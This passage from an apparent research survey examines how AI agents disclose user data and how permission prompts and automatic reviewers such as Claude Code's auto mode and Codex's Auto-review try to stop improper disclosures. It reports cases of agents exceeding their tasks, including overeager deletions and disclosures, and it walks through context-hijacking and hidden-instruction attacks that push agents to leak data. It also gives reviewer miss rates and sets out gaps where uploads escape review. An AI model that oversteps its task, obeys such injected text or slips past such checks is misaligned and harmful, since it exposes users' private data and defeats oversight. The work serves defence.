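Participants in Zhang's study had to spot a disclosure inside a longer message. A permission prompt can instead describe the disclosure itself, which may make it easier to judge. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount of money involved.

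One group of 34 people answered a prompt for every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The table shows how often people in these two groups approved each unnecessary action when they saw a prompt for it.

| Action beyond the assigned task | Prompt for every action | Prompt because the user's rule was "ask" |
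|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 | 31 of 31 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 | 19 of 31 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 | 17 of 29 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 | 15 of 23 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 | 15 of 31 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 | 19 of 31 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 | 17 of 23 |

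The group with a prompt for every action blocked about 60 percent of the unnecessary actions and allowed 94 percent of the necessary ones, so they were telling good requests from bad, not just refusing more of everything. They most often refused the public travel post (27 of 34 people), the clearest disclosure among the seven. Nearly all approved the call to the airport, perhaps because it seemed helpful.

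This is much better than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's test, but several things made the task easier. More than a third of Yan's requests went beyond the task, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands, and they had just answered eight questions about what they would let an assistant do. The whole study took about 11 minutes, so they had little time to get tired. They had no real money or reputation at stake, and most of the unnecessary actions would have been annoying rather than dangerous.

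People who set rules first blocked a smaller share of unnecessary actions than people who got a prompt for every action, by about 20 percentage points after statistical adjustment. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, including 31 of 35 rules about sending or publishing, and then often approved what the agent proposed. The study can't show why. People who had set a rule may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk, but those who chose "ask" may also have differed from the others to begin with.

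Their earlier preferences didn't predict their answers very well either. Before the simulated day, participants had said whether the agent should ever take some of the same actions. The "ask" rules later produced 56 prompts for actions that the person had said the agent should never take, and people approved 24 of them. Participants in every group still reported feeling highly in control, so asking users whether they feel in control is a poor way to test a permission system.

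No published study seems to have tested whether people catch an occasional bad request in a long series of requests to share their own data, nearly all of them appropriate, which is what users would face if an agent prompted them for each disclosure. Zhang and colleagues tested one disclosure per person. Yan's simulated day mixed a few disclosures with purchases and deletions, and the study doesn't report whether people became less careful as it went on.

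The app-store experiment comes closest to the repeated requests that an agent's user would face, and two of its four forbidden permissions concerned the user's data. But more than a third of the lists that students saw contained a forbidden permission, so they regularly had reason to refuse. Bad disclosures would probably be much rarer, and an agent's user might go weeks without a reason to refuse one. The students could also memorise the four permissions to reject. An agent's user has no such list, because they should give their passport number to the airline but not to the entry-rules site.

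## Can software decide which disclosures a person would allow?

Software that answers permission prompts for the user has no fixed list of forbidden data. Researchers have tried basing its decisions on the norms of the situation or on the user's past choices. The automatic reviewers in Claude Code and Codex mainly check for signs that the user has already authorised the step.

### Contextual integrity

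Contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who set it out in 2004. The theory describes a flow by five parameters. Four of them are the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about) and the type of information. The fifth is the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information moves, such as a promise not to pass it on. In the flight check-in, changing any one of them can turn a normal flow into an objectionable one:

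| Parameter | In the airline's check-in form | A change that could make the flow inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The traveller's agent | A hotel that kept the number from an earlier stay |
| Recipient | The airline | The entry-rules site |
| Subject | The traveller | A colleague whose passport scan is in the same folder |
| Information type | Passport number | The doctor's email about a heart condition |
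| Transmission principle | The airline uses the number only for check-in | The airline may also use it for marketing |

The theory doesn't say what the norms are. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to agents but calls defining the norms an open problem. It instead gives its agent a short instruction to share what is necessary to achieve the goal. To follow this instruction, the agent has to know what airlines, doctors and restaurants normally need, which language models can often guess from their training text.

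### Choosing the data before the conversation starts

Bagdasarian and colleagues first tested an ordinary agent with access to the user's whole profile. When a restaurant or recruiter asked a question, the agent reasoned about whether answering was appropriate, then answered or refused. When the other party asked plainly, an agent using Google's Gemini Ultra withheld 94.4 percent of the information it should have.

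The researchers then had the other party lie about the situation, an attack they call context hijacking. In one example, a restaurant taking a booking tells the agent that aliens have invaded and that it must reveal the user's age to save the Earth. Under these attacks, the share of private information the agent withheld fell to 45.2 percent.

Most personal facts are harder to protect than a secret that nobody should ever learn, because they have some proper recipient and an attacker only has to convince the agent that it is dealing with that recipient. An agent that rightly gives medical details to a doctor will also give them to a restaurant if it mistakes the restaurant for a doctor. The researchers could generate such pretexts automatically by asking a model to invent one convincing reason to share a given fact.

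AirGapAgent avoids this by using two models. One of them, the minimiser, receives the user's task t and all the user's data U, and picks out the data the task needs:

U_min = M(t, U)

The other model talks to the outside party. It receives each question q, but only the selected data:

answer = A(q, t, U_min)

The question never reaches the minimiser, so a false story can't change the selection. The restaurant may still fool the second model, but it can get only what the minimiser selected for a restaurant booking, perhaps a name and a phone number. If a legitimate recipient needs more, as when a doctor asks about exercise habits, the system refers the request to the user.

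The table shows how much private information each design withheld.

| Model | Ordinary agent, plain questions | Ordinary agent, hijacking | AirGapAgent, plain questions | AirGapAgent, hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 97.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 97.0% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 95.7% | 90.9% |

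However, the minimiser sometimes left out data the task needed. With Gemini Ultra and plain questions, the share of appropriate questions the agent answered correctly fell from 98.9 to 88.7 percent.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones are much harder to fool. The separation is still useful because it doesn't depend on the second model detecting a lie, but it needs a clear request from the user. When the researchers gave the minimiser only the general area, such as health or recommendations, instead of the specific task, average protection fell from 96.8 to 68.6 percent, even against plain questions. A request like "sort out my trip" would give the minimiser similarly little information.

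The test also shows which disclosures a model labels as normal. Gemini Ultra labeled which of 26 profile fields would be appropriate to share for each of eight tasks, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. When they repeated the process 25 times, only one of the 208 labels ever changed. This consistency makes a system predictable, but it doesn't show that people would agree with the labels, and some of them were odd. The labels allowed the agent to tell a recruiter about the user's vacation preferences, on the grounds that an employer might need certainty when scheduling shifts. They never allowed it to share a home address, even with a doctor's office.

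### Learning one person's choices

Norms describe what people generally expect, but a particular user may want something else. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested whether a model could learn individual preferences. They recruited 205 people in the United States, excluded two for invalid responses, and asked the rest to imagine training a personal assistant.

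Each participant answered 20 questions about imagined tasks in areas such as travel, finance and health. For each piece of data, they chose one of four answers: "Yes, always share", "Yes, but ask me next time", "No, but ask me next time" or "No, never share". Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need. Every question came with a warning that the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data.

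Over-sharing was more common than under-sharing: 97.0 percent of participants shared unneeded data at least once, and 91.1 percent withheld needed data at least once. Participants had also said which data they thought the agent would need, so the researchers could compare those beliefs with the permissions they gave.

| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | How often the participant shared it |
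|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 88.9% |
| Yes | No | 67.1% |
| No | Yes | About 78% |
| No | No | 37.6% |

The third row is the worrying one for permission prompts. When the agent wrongly presented data as necessary and participants believed it, they shared that data nearly as readily as data the task needed. In most of these cases they chose "ask me next time", but by then the recipient would already have the data.

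Participants often made the opposite error with the most sensitive data. They withheld passport information in 54.0 percent of cases and Social Security numbers in 46.3 percent, although the tasks needed them. An agent that followed the passport answers would have been unable to finish a task like the flight check-in more than half the time. But the researchers had decided what each task needed, partly with a model's help. The answers also had no real consequences, and some participants may have preferred to type in a passport number themselves.

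The researchers then built a predictor that combines two methods. The main one gives a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, the user's past answers as examples, along with their age range, education, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. The model outputs a prediction of the user's next answer and a confidence level. The other method is collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products. It finds people who have answered similarly and predicts that the user will choose as they did. The predictor adds the most confident of these predictions to the language model's examples.

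The predictor was right 85.1 percent of the time on questions it hadn't encountered. It wrongly predicted that people would share 15.2 percent of the data they had refused to share. Its accuracy rose to 94.4 percent when it answered only high-confidence cases, but those made up 25.9 percent of requests, so the user would still have to decide the rest.

Even 85.1 percent is less impressive than it seems, because participants allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions, so a program that always predicted "share" would have been right 69.3 percent of the time. The predictor was right 66.9 percent of the time without any past answers from the user, and 77.7 percent after the user had answered questions about one to four tasks.

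The test also left out the harder decisions. Wu and colleagues tested predictions only against answers of "always" and "never", because the other two options leave the next decision open. For data the tasks needed, "always" and "never" made up about 45 percent of participants' answers. In the remaining cases, participants wanted the agent to ask again, perhaps because their answer would depend on the details.

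Accuracy also varied a lot between people. The predictor was right every time for 12.7 percent of participants, but only 49.0 percent of the time for one participant who shared freely in some areas and refused in others. The phone studies also found that prediction worked worst for users whose answers depended on the situation. Predictions were also poor for some of the data that matters most, with 59.1 percent accuracy for payment details and 71.4 percent for driver's licence numbers. Most of those errors were refusals to share data that the person would have shared.

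### When the person's own choice is a mistake

Software that perfectly predicted users' decisions would have repeated every mistake in that table. If an agent claimed that a hotel-review site needed the user's passport number, and the user would have believed it, the software would correctly predict a "yes" and send the number. In the earlier study of agent-written replies, people also chose messages containing disclosures that they later rated as harmful. Software that predicted those choices would have scored well for accuracy and sent the messages.

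Predicting users' choices can still be reasonable, because the data belongs to them and they may have good reasons for sharing more than a task needs. Someone might happily send a plumber extra photos of the kitchen, and a system that allowed only necessary disclosures would keep blocking them. Software that overrules people for their own good also needs better judgement than theirs, and the odd labels in the AirGapAgent test suggest that a model's judgements about norms won't always be better.

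But the mistakes in Wu's study often came from a false belief about the task, and software can sometimes check such a belief. For example, an airline's form may show whether it needs a passport number for a flight, though whether the user minds the airline having the number is a matter of preference. A system could send data without asking only when the task needs it and the user would probably agree. It could act more freely on a prediction that the user would refuse, because withholding data by mistake usually causes a delay, while a recipient can keep data sent by mistake.

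Even a considered "yes" from the user gives only the user's consent. If the passport belongs to a colleague, the user's past choices are poor evidence of what the colleague would accept. Norms are a better guide in this case because they can cover people who never use the agent.

### What Claude Code's reviewer receives

Anthropic took a different approach with auto mode, launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). The reviewer applies written rules about dangerous actions and then checks the conversation for the user's authorisation. It doesn't predict how the user would answer a prompt.

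In the original design, as Anthropic describes it, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or tool results. It also reads the project's standing instructions. By November 2026, Claude Code had stopped sending the reviewer simple lookups such as file reads. Anthropic leaves out the agent's messages so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user approved it earlier. It leaves out tool results because they can contain injected instructions. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

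Anthropic also tested other combinations. A reviewer that received everything was worse at catching agents that went beyond their instructions, possibly because the agent's own account influenced it. One that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

Some disclosures are harder to judge when the reviewer doesn't see tool results. If the agent writes a diagnosis into an email, the reviewer can read it in the tool call, but if the agent attaches a file, the reviewer may have little more than the file's name and whatever the user said about it. Developers can partly fix this with a hook that adds a note to a tool's result for the reviewer. For example, a hook that uses software to recognise passport numbers could report that a file contains one without passing on the file's text.

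### Two stages and their error rates

The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons about the action before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Some of the synthetic attempts hid login credentials in web addresses or pushed code to untrusted repositories.

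| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data exfiltration missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it lets through dangerous actions that the first stage caught. With only 52 real cases, the true rate behind the 17 percent figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. These cases are still closer to ordinary use than the synthetic ones, because a real agent was trying to help its user. They included deletions and other damage as well as disclosures.

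Suppose one action in 1,000 is an improper disclosure, and the reviewer performs as it did on the harmless and synthetic sets. In 100,000 actions, it would stop about 94 of the 100 improper disclosures, along with about 400 harmless actions. Only about one block in five would be justified. That is tolerable because the agent usually has to retry only once after a block. It receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

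The later tests with Apollo Research, in which the share of missed attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent, included some attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic. The improved reviewer caught about half of the secret attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. The improvement therefore didn't come only from memorising the attacks Apollo had shared. Apollo designed its attacks to defeat the reviewer, so the 7 percent can't be compared with the earlier 5.7 or 17 percent. When it announced these results, Anthropic didn't say whether the stricter reviewer also blocks more harmless actions.

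### Rules about data and destinations

To judge a disclosure, the reviewer must distinguish destinations inside the user's own organisation from those outside it. By default, it trusts the working directory and the remote repositories configured for it when the session began. If the agent adds a remote repository during the session, the reviewer treats it as external. A company can list other trusted repositories, storage and web domains, writing each entry as an ordinary sentence. Claude Code ignores such lists in a project's own settings files, because otherwise anyone who contributed to the project could declare their own server trusted.

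A destination may be trusted with some kinds of data but not others. According to Anthropic, a private repository is an acceptable place for confidential material, but the fact that it is private never justifies putting passwords or personal data in it. A company could therefore store its product plans there, but not a customer's home address. A company can also list where it keeps sensitive data and who may receive data from each place. These entries resemble the recipient labels in information-flow control, except that a model interprets them rather than ordinary software enforcing them.

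By November 2026, the default rules went into considerable detail about disclosure. Anthropic lists these among the things the reviewer blocks:

- sensitive details in anything sent, uploaded or published to other people, unless the user's own message authorised those details for that recipient
- live personal data, such as an email address from a company's database, in a proposed code change or bug report, unless the user named both the data and the recipient
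- material from a sensitive local file in a code upload or public post, unless the user named both the source and the destination
- a link to a public paste or diagram service if the address itself contains the content, unless the user named the service

These rules require consent to send particular data to a particular recipient, which the rules of manual mode never do. Under them, "check me in for tomorrow's flight" probably wouldn't authorise the agent to send the passport number, while "check me in and give the airline my passport number" probably would. Anthropic reads approvals narrowly in general. A user who writes "you can force-push" hasn't authorised anything, because they haven't named the branch (a line of work in a repository) that the agent may overwrite. An approval also covers only one action unless the user makes clear that it covers later ones.

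Users can forbid actions in the same way. If they write "don't push", the reviewer blocks uploads to the repository until they lift the ban. But it finds the ban by rereading the conversation each time, and Claude Code shortens long conversations by summarising them. A summary can omit the ban, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

The reviewer should never approve what Anthropic calls data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets somewhere external, whatever the user writes. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The ban protects users who have been tricked into asking for a leak, as in Anthropic's internal exercise with the disguised setup prompt. However, someone who replaces the built-in list of unconditional bans in the settings also removes this one.

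Because of the ban, the reviewer has to distinguish exfiltration from disclosures that the user can authorise, which is difficult. For example, the user can authorise sending a client list to an outside accountant by naming the list and the accountant, but not if the reviewer judges it to be exfiltration. The rules give examples of both, but the reviewer has to decide which one applies.

### How Codex's Auto-review differs

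OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that when Codex needs to leave its sandbox, a second agent handles the approvals that would otherwise go to the user. In its example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have prompted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

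The two reviewers receive different information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, as of May 2026, the Codex reviewer gets a shortened record of the conversation that includes tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also make read-only lookups, but rarely does. It may therefore have a file's contents before the agent sends the file, which Claude Code's reviewer often doesn't. However, it is also more exposed to injected text and to the agent's own justifications.

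| | Auto mode (first published figures) | Auto-review (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools | Steps that need approval to go beyond the sandbox or to use certain tools or new websites |
| Receives tool results | No | Yes |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of tool calls | 0.9% of reviewed actions that users had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
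| Attempts to leak data missed | 5.7% of synthetic cases | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections, including leaks |

The error rates don't show which reviewer is better, because each company wrote its own tests. In the independent test described earlier, some prompt injections succeeded against Codex with Auto-review and none succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. That test measured the agent and its reviewer together, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

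Auto-review never examines an action that the sandbox already permits. This hardly matters for disclosure when the network is off. But if a user turns on network access for all commands, the agent can upload data without approval or review. Claude Code has a similar but smaller gap. If a narrow rule allows a particular script, the script runs without review, even when the agent gives it an unexpected file to send. Users can close this gap with a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the reviewer.

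OpenAI also gives the user's authorisation more weight. In its account of how its staff use Codex, OpenAI says Auto-review can approve high-risk actions if the user has authorised them sufficiently. After a denial, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. Auto-review then reassesses the action in light of the approval, but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that type of denial.

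### Does earlier consent cover this disclosure?

Both reviewers have to determine whether something the user said earlier permits what the agent is about to do. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its reviewer had allowed and found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as permission. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), and the reviewer took this to cover overwriting the project's history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found caused more problems than it solved.

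This mistake can happen often with disclosures, because people seldom list the data they want shared. If the traveller writes, "Send Maria my travel details," that surely covers the flight number and arrival time. It might cover the hotel's address, and it probably doesn't cover the passport number, although all four appear in the same booking email. Approval to send Maria last week's itinerary may or may not cover this week's version, which also contains the door code for a rented flat. A strict reviewer would block many messages that the traveller wanted to send, while a lenient one would treat almost any request as permission.

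Consent is harder to trace when one agent gives part of a job to another, because the second agent's instructions come from the first agent and not from the user. Those instructions would look like a clear request from the user to a reviewer that examined only the second agent's conversation. Anthropic therefore has its reviewer check the task when the first agent hands it over, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user wrote.

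A saved permission like GAAP's would remove some of the guesswork, because software could look up whether Maria may have the passport number. It would also catch substitutions like the one in GAAP's tests, where a judging model let through a Social Security number in place of a phone number. But it works only for data that someone has stored as a separate item. If the agent writes Maria a paragraph about the trip and mentions that the traveller is seeing a heart specialist there, a model still has to decide whether the appointment counts as a travel detail.

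## When should an agent ask, and what should it say?

An automatic reviewer that can't tell whether a heart appointment counts as a travel detail could allow the message to Maria, block it, or ask the traveller. Asking prevents nothing if the traveller approves the message without reading it. It only takes up their time, and they may read the next prompt less carefully too.

### A rule for when to ask

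*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) addresses a milder version of this problem. It describes LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

Let q be that probability, u(A,G) the value of acting when the user wants the meeting, and u(A,¬G) the value of acting when they don't. The expected value of acting is

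q × u(A,G) + (1 − q) × u(A,¬G)

The formulas for doing nothing and for asking have the same form. Asking is usually worse than acting on a correct guess, because it bothers the user needlessly, but better than acting on a wrong one. This gives two thresholds for q. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between them, and acted above the higher one. The thresholds can depend on the situation. For example, unwanted help is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so the software should be surer before it acts.

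Horvitz's model has no term for a user who gives the wrong answer. That hardly matters for a calendar, since people know whether they want a meeting, but it matters a lot for disclosures. Let p be the chance that a disclosure is unwanted, d the chance that the person catches it if asked, and H the harm it would do. Let c be the cost of the interruption and f the cost of the attention it takes from later prompts. The expected losses are

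- pH if the agent sends the data without asking
- p(1 − d)H + c + f if it asks first

Asking is therefore better than sending when

p × d × H > c + f

The harm from fatigue, f, can be large. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, testers caught about 17 percent of them early in a session and 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. If the prompts caused that whole decline, each one lowered the catch rate by about 0.24 percentage points. If 50 more prompts will follow and one in 100 concerns an unwanted disclosure, the expected harm from missing more of those disclosures is 50 × 0.01 × 0.0024 × H, or 0.0012H. The benefit of asking now is 0.01 × 0.17 × H, or 0.0017H, so fatigue alone would cancel about 70 percent of it. This estimate is rough because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

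The other alternative is blocking, which has an expected loss of (1 − p)B, where B is the loss from stopping a disclosure the user wanted. The next table gives the best choice when the loss is 1 unit in total for a prompt, 10 for a wrongly blocked step and 1,000 for an unwanted disclosure. These values are invented, and the calculation assumes that people never refuse a disclosure they want.

| Chance that the person catches an unwanted disclosure | Send without asking if p is below | Ask if p is between | Block if p is above |
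|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | Never | 1.0% |
| 17% | 0.6% | 0.6% and 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% and 1.8% | 1.8% |

If users are inattentive, asking is never the best choice with these penalties, however uncertain the software is. Uncertainty is a reason to ask only if the user's answer is likely to be better than the software's guess.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps that send something out, and ten of them are disclosures the user wouldn't want. A filter like Anthropic's automatic reviewer would flag 94.3 percent of the ten, or about nine, and 0.4 percent of the other 990, or about four, for a total of about 13 flags.

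| Policy | Prompts | Unwanted disclosures stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every step; people catch 5% | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Ask only about flagged steps; people catch 17% | About 13 | 1.6 |
| Block flagged steps | 0 | 9.4 |

The example is only illustrative, because its rates come from different settings. The 5 and 17 percent come from paid testers looking at dangerous commands, the 94.3 percent from synthetic attempts to leak data, and the 0.4 percent from employees' ordinary tool calls of all kinds. The rate of one unwanted disclosure in 100 is an assumption.

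Even so, the gap between the last two rows is too wide to depend on the exact numbers. The filter finds nine of the ten leaks, but asking a person who approves most of them lets nearly eight of those nine through. Someone who never tired and caught 17 percent of the leaks over all 1,000 prompts would still stop only 1.7 of the ten, so fatigue isn't the main problem.

Blocking also stops about four disclosures the user wanted. Asking would let most of those through, so it would be better if losing a wanted disclosure were about twice as bad as making an unwanted one. That seems unlikely for a medical record, especially as the agent can usually try another way after a block. But the better policy also depends on how common unwanted disclosures are. If only one step in 1,000 made an unwanted disclosure, four flags in five would be false alarms, and asking would be better whenever losing a wanted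 disclosure was at least a fifth as bad as making an unwanted one. An agent that drafts routine replies for a small business might well be in that position.

### Do people pay more attention to rare prompts?

A person who sees 13 prompts instead of 1,000 might read them more carefully. If they caught half of the flagged leaks, asking would stop 4.7 of the ten leaks. People left the page after 76.8 percent of Chrome's malware warnings and 92.8 percent of Firefox's. If they rejected flagged leaks at those rates, asking would stop 7.2 or 8.8. Asking would then stop almost as many leaks as blocking, while still allowing most of the disclosures the person wants.

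Some evidence suggests that a clear sign of trouble restores people's attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants often missed faults that passed the automatic checks but remained highly confident. They readily identified faulty code when the checks visibly failed. In earlier interviews, one person recalled that finding an invented citation "snapped me out of it". A flag on a disclosure might work similarly, although a failed check is stronger evidence of a fault than a model's suspicion.

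In Yan's experiment, by contrast, people who first set their own rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but still approved more of the unnecessary actions. They approved 133 of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead in their group. However, eleven prompts in a few minutes aren't rare, and nothing marked the risky ones as different.

Designers who want users to pay as much attention to prompts as they do to malware warnings should therefore show prompts only in cases where they are seldom wrong, and have them advise against sending. Users will find prompts less credible if they appear whenever the software is unsure.

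### What information should a prompt include?

Better information can also raise the catch rate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for permission prompts. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

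The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each design. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's stated restriction.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
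| The above, the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last design showed the user's restriction first, in the user's own words. Just above the buttons was a statement that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The statement didn't label this a violation, so the participant still had to compare it with the restriction. The participant could check the statement by opening the log entries it was based on.

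Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts added 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but this further gain could be chance, since the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Half the requests were unsafe, so participants had much more reason to be suspicious than an ordinary user would. Participants also rated the two fullest designs as markedly more demanding than the short description.

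In the worked example, the last row's catch rate of 75.8 percent would stop about seven of the ten unwanted disclosures. At 33 seconds each, 13 such prompts would take about seven minutes, while 1,000 would take more than nine hours. Detailed prompts are still needed with a filter, but the filter may be what makes them practical.

A disclosure prompt should take the data and the recipient from the actual tool call, not from the agent's description of it, which may be wrong. The approval should lapse if either changes afterwards. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed a travel agent whose activity list recorded a click on July 4th when the screen showed July 9th. A clear summary can also make users overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested ways to present an agent's steps. As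 Hossain and colleagues describe the results, a design that helped people find errors faster also made them more confident when they were wrong.

For the traveller at the entry-rules site, a prompt along these lines would cover the data, the recipient, the purpose and the person concerned:

> Send your passport number to this entry-rules site? You asked to check in for a flight. The site isn't part of the airline, and it can also look up the rules by nationality.
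>
> Look up by nationality / Send the number this once / Don't send it to this site

The last button shows what a refusal covers, which users can't always tell. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent continue in another way, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. If the traveller refuses, the software should also stop the agent from putting the number in a web address or a message to the site's support desk.

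### How much should one answer cover?

To get quotes from five plumbers, the user could give one approval that lists the three items of data and the five companies, instead of answering 15 separate questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes this as plan-level approval, in which the user approves the plan instead of each step.

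For this to work, the plan has to list the data the agent will share. If the plan is only "contact plumbers for quotes", the user can't see which disclosures to object to. Even a detailed plan can't cover what the agent doesn't yet know. If one plumber's form turns out to require a date of birth, the software should treat that as outside the approval and either ask again or leave that plumber out.

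How long an approval lasts is a separate choice. Most prompts offer "allow once" or "always allow", and "always" usually covers the whole tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that offers narrower permanent approvals, such as emailing files from one folder to one recipient. ConLeash describes each tool call by what it reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what it changes. A new call passes without a prompt if it is no broader than an approved one in any of these respects. This comparison uses the same kind of ordering as Denning's lattice.

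In a test, 16 people chose a permanent approval in 46.3 percent of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with ordinary buttons. ConLeash let 41.9 percent of calls through because an earlier answer covered them. Before the test, 13 of the 16 had said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, so offering a narrow version of that button seems wise.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions, with 1,435 tool calls from six developers. By their definition, 291 calls went beyond what the user had approved. A blanket "always allow" caught none of these, Claude Code's auto mode caught six and ConLeash caught 278. Auto mode scored low partly because it is designed to catch dangerous actions, and most of these calls were harmless in themselves. ConLeash enforces the limits of consent much more strictly, but with 278 flags, users would have to answer a prompt for nearly one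 call in five.

A sensible default is for approval of a disclosure to expire when the job ends, so that the plumbers can't still get the user's address from the agent next year. Permanent approval makes more sense for a recurring pair, such as a passport number and the airline someone flies with every month, and GAAP already saves permissions in that form. ConLeash can't yet express a time limit such as "allow for today".

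Users may also want to state a ban in advance. Participants in the ConLeash study wrote 48 bans, such as never sending a tax form to others, and the software enforced 45 correctly. It failed on vague ones like "don't touch my photos". When users are sure about something, a ban takes less of their attention than a prompt because they don't have to think about it later.

### When should the prompt appear?

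Horvitz found that LookOut's users wanted time to read a message before getting help with it, and more time for longer messages. An agent's user has usually turned to something else, so an early prompt interrupts them before there is much to decide, and they may be gone by the time a late one appears.

For ordinary mistakes, Zhou and colleagues calculate when a check saves the most time. They compare the time a user spends checking with the time the user would spend finding an error later, plus the time the agent would need to redo its work. If each step has a 90 percent chance of being right, all ten steps of a job will be right only 35 percent of the time, so waiting until the end of a long job to check often wastes time. In a simulation with 48 people, checks at the calculated points cut completion time by 13.54 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred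 them.

Under the model's assumptions, the agent can redo a wrong step. An agent can redo a booking for the wrong date, but it can't take back the passport number it sent with the booking. The check on a disclosure therefore has to come before the data leaves, even if a later check would save time. OpenAI's guidance places the check before the agent starts typing.

Checks for ordinary mistakes can still help, because an early error may change who receives the data. If the agent picks the wrong airline in its second step, it may ask in its tenth whether it can send a passport number to a company the traveller has never booked with. The best time for a combined prompt is often after the agent has chosen the recipients and learned which data each one requires, but before it sends anything. In the plumber example, that is after it has read their forms and before it fills in the first one.

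### Offering to send less

With a yes-or-no prompt, the user must choose between finishing the task and protecting the data. Often the agent could finish the task while sharing less, for example by giving the entry-rules site only a nationality, or by confirming to the airline that a passenger is over 18 without giving a date of birth. Offering such an option reduces H in the rule even if the user approves it without much thought.

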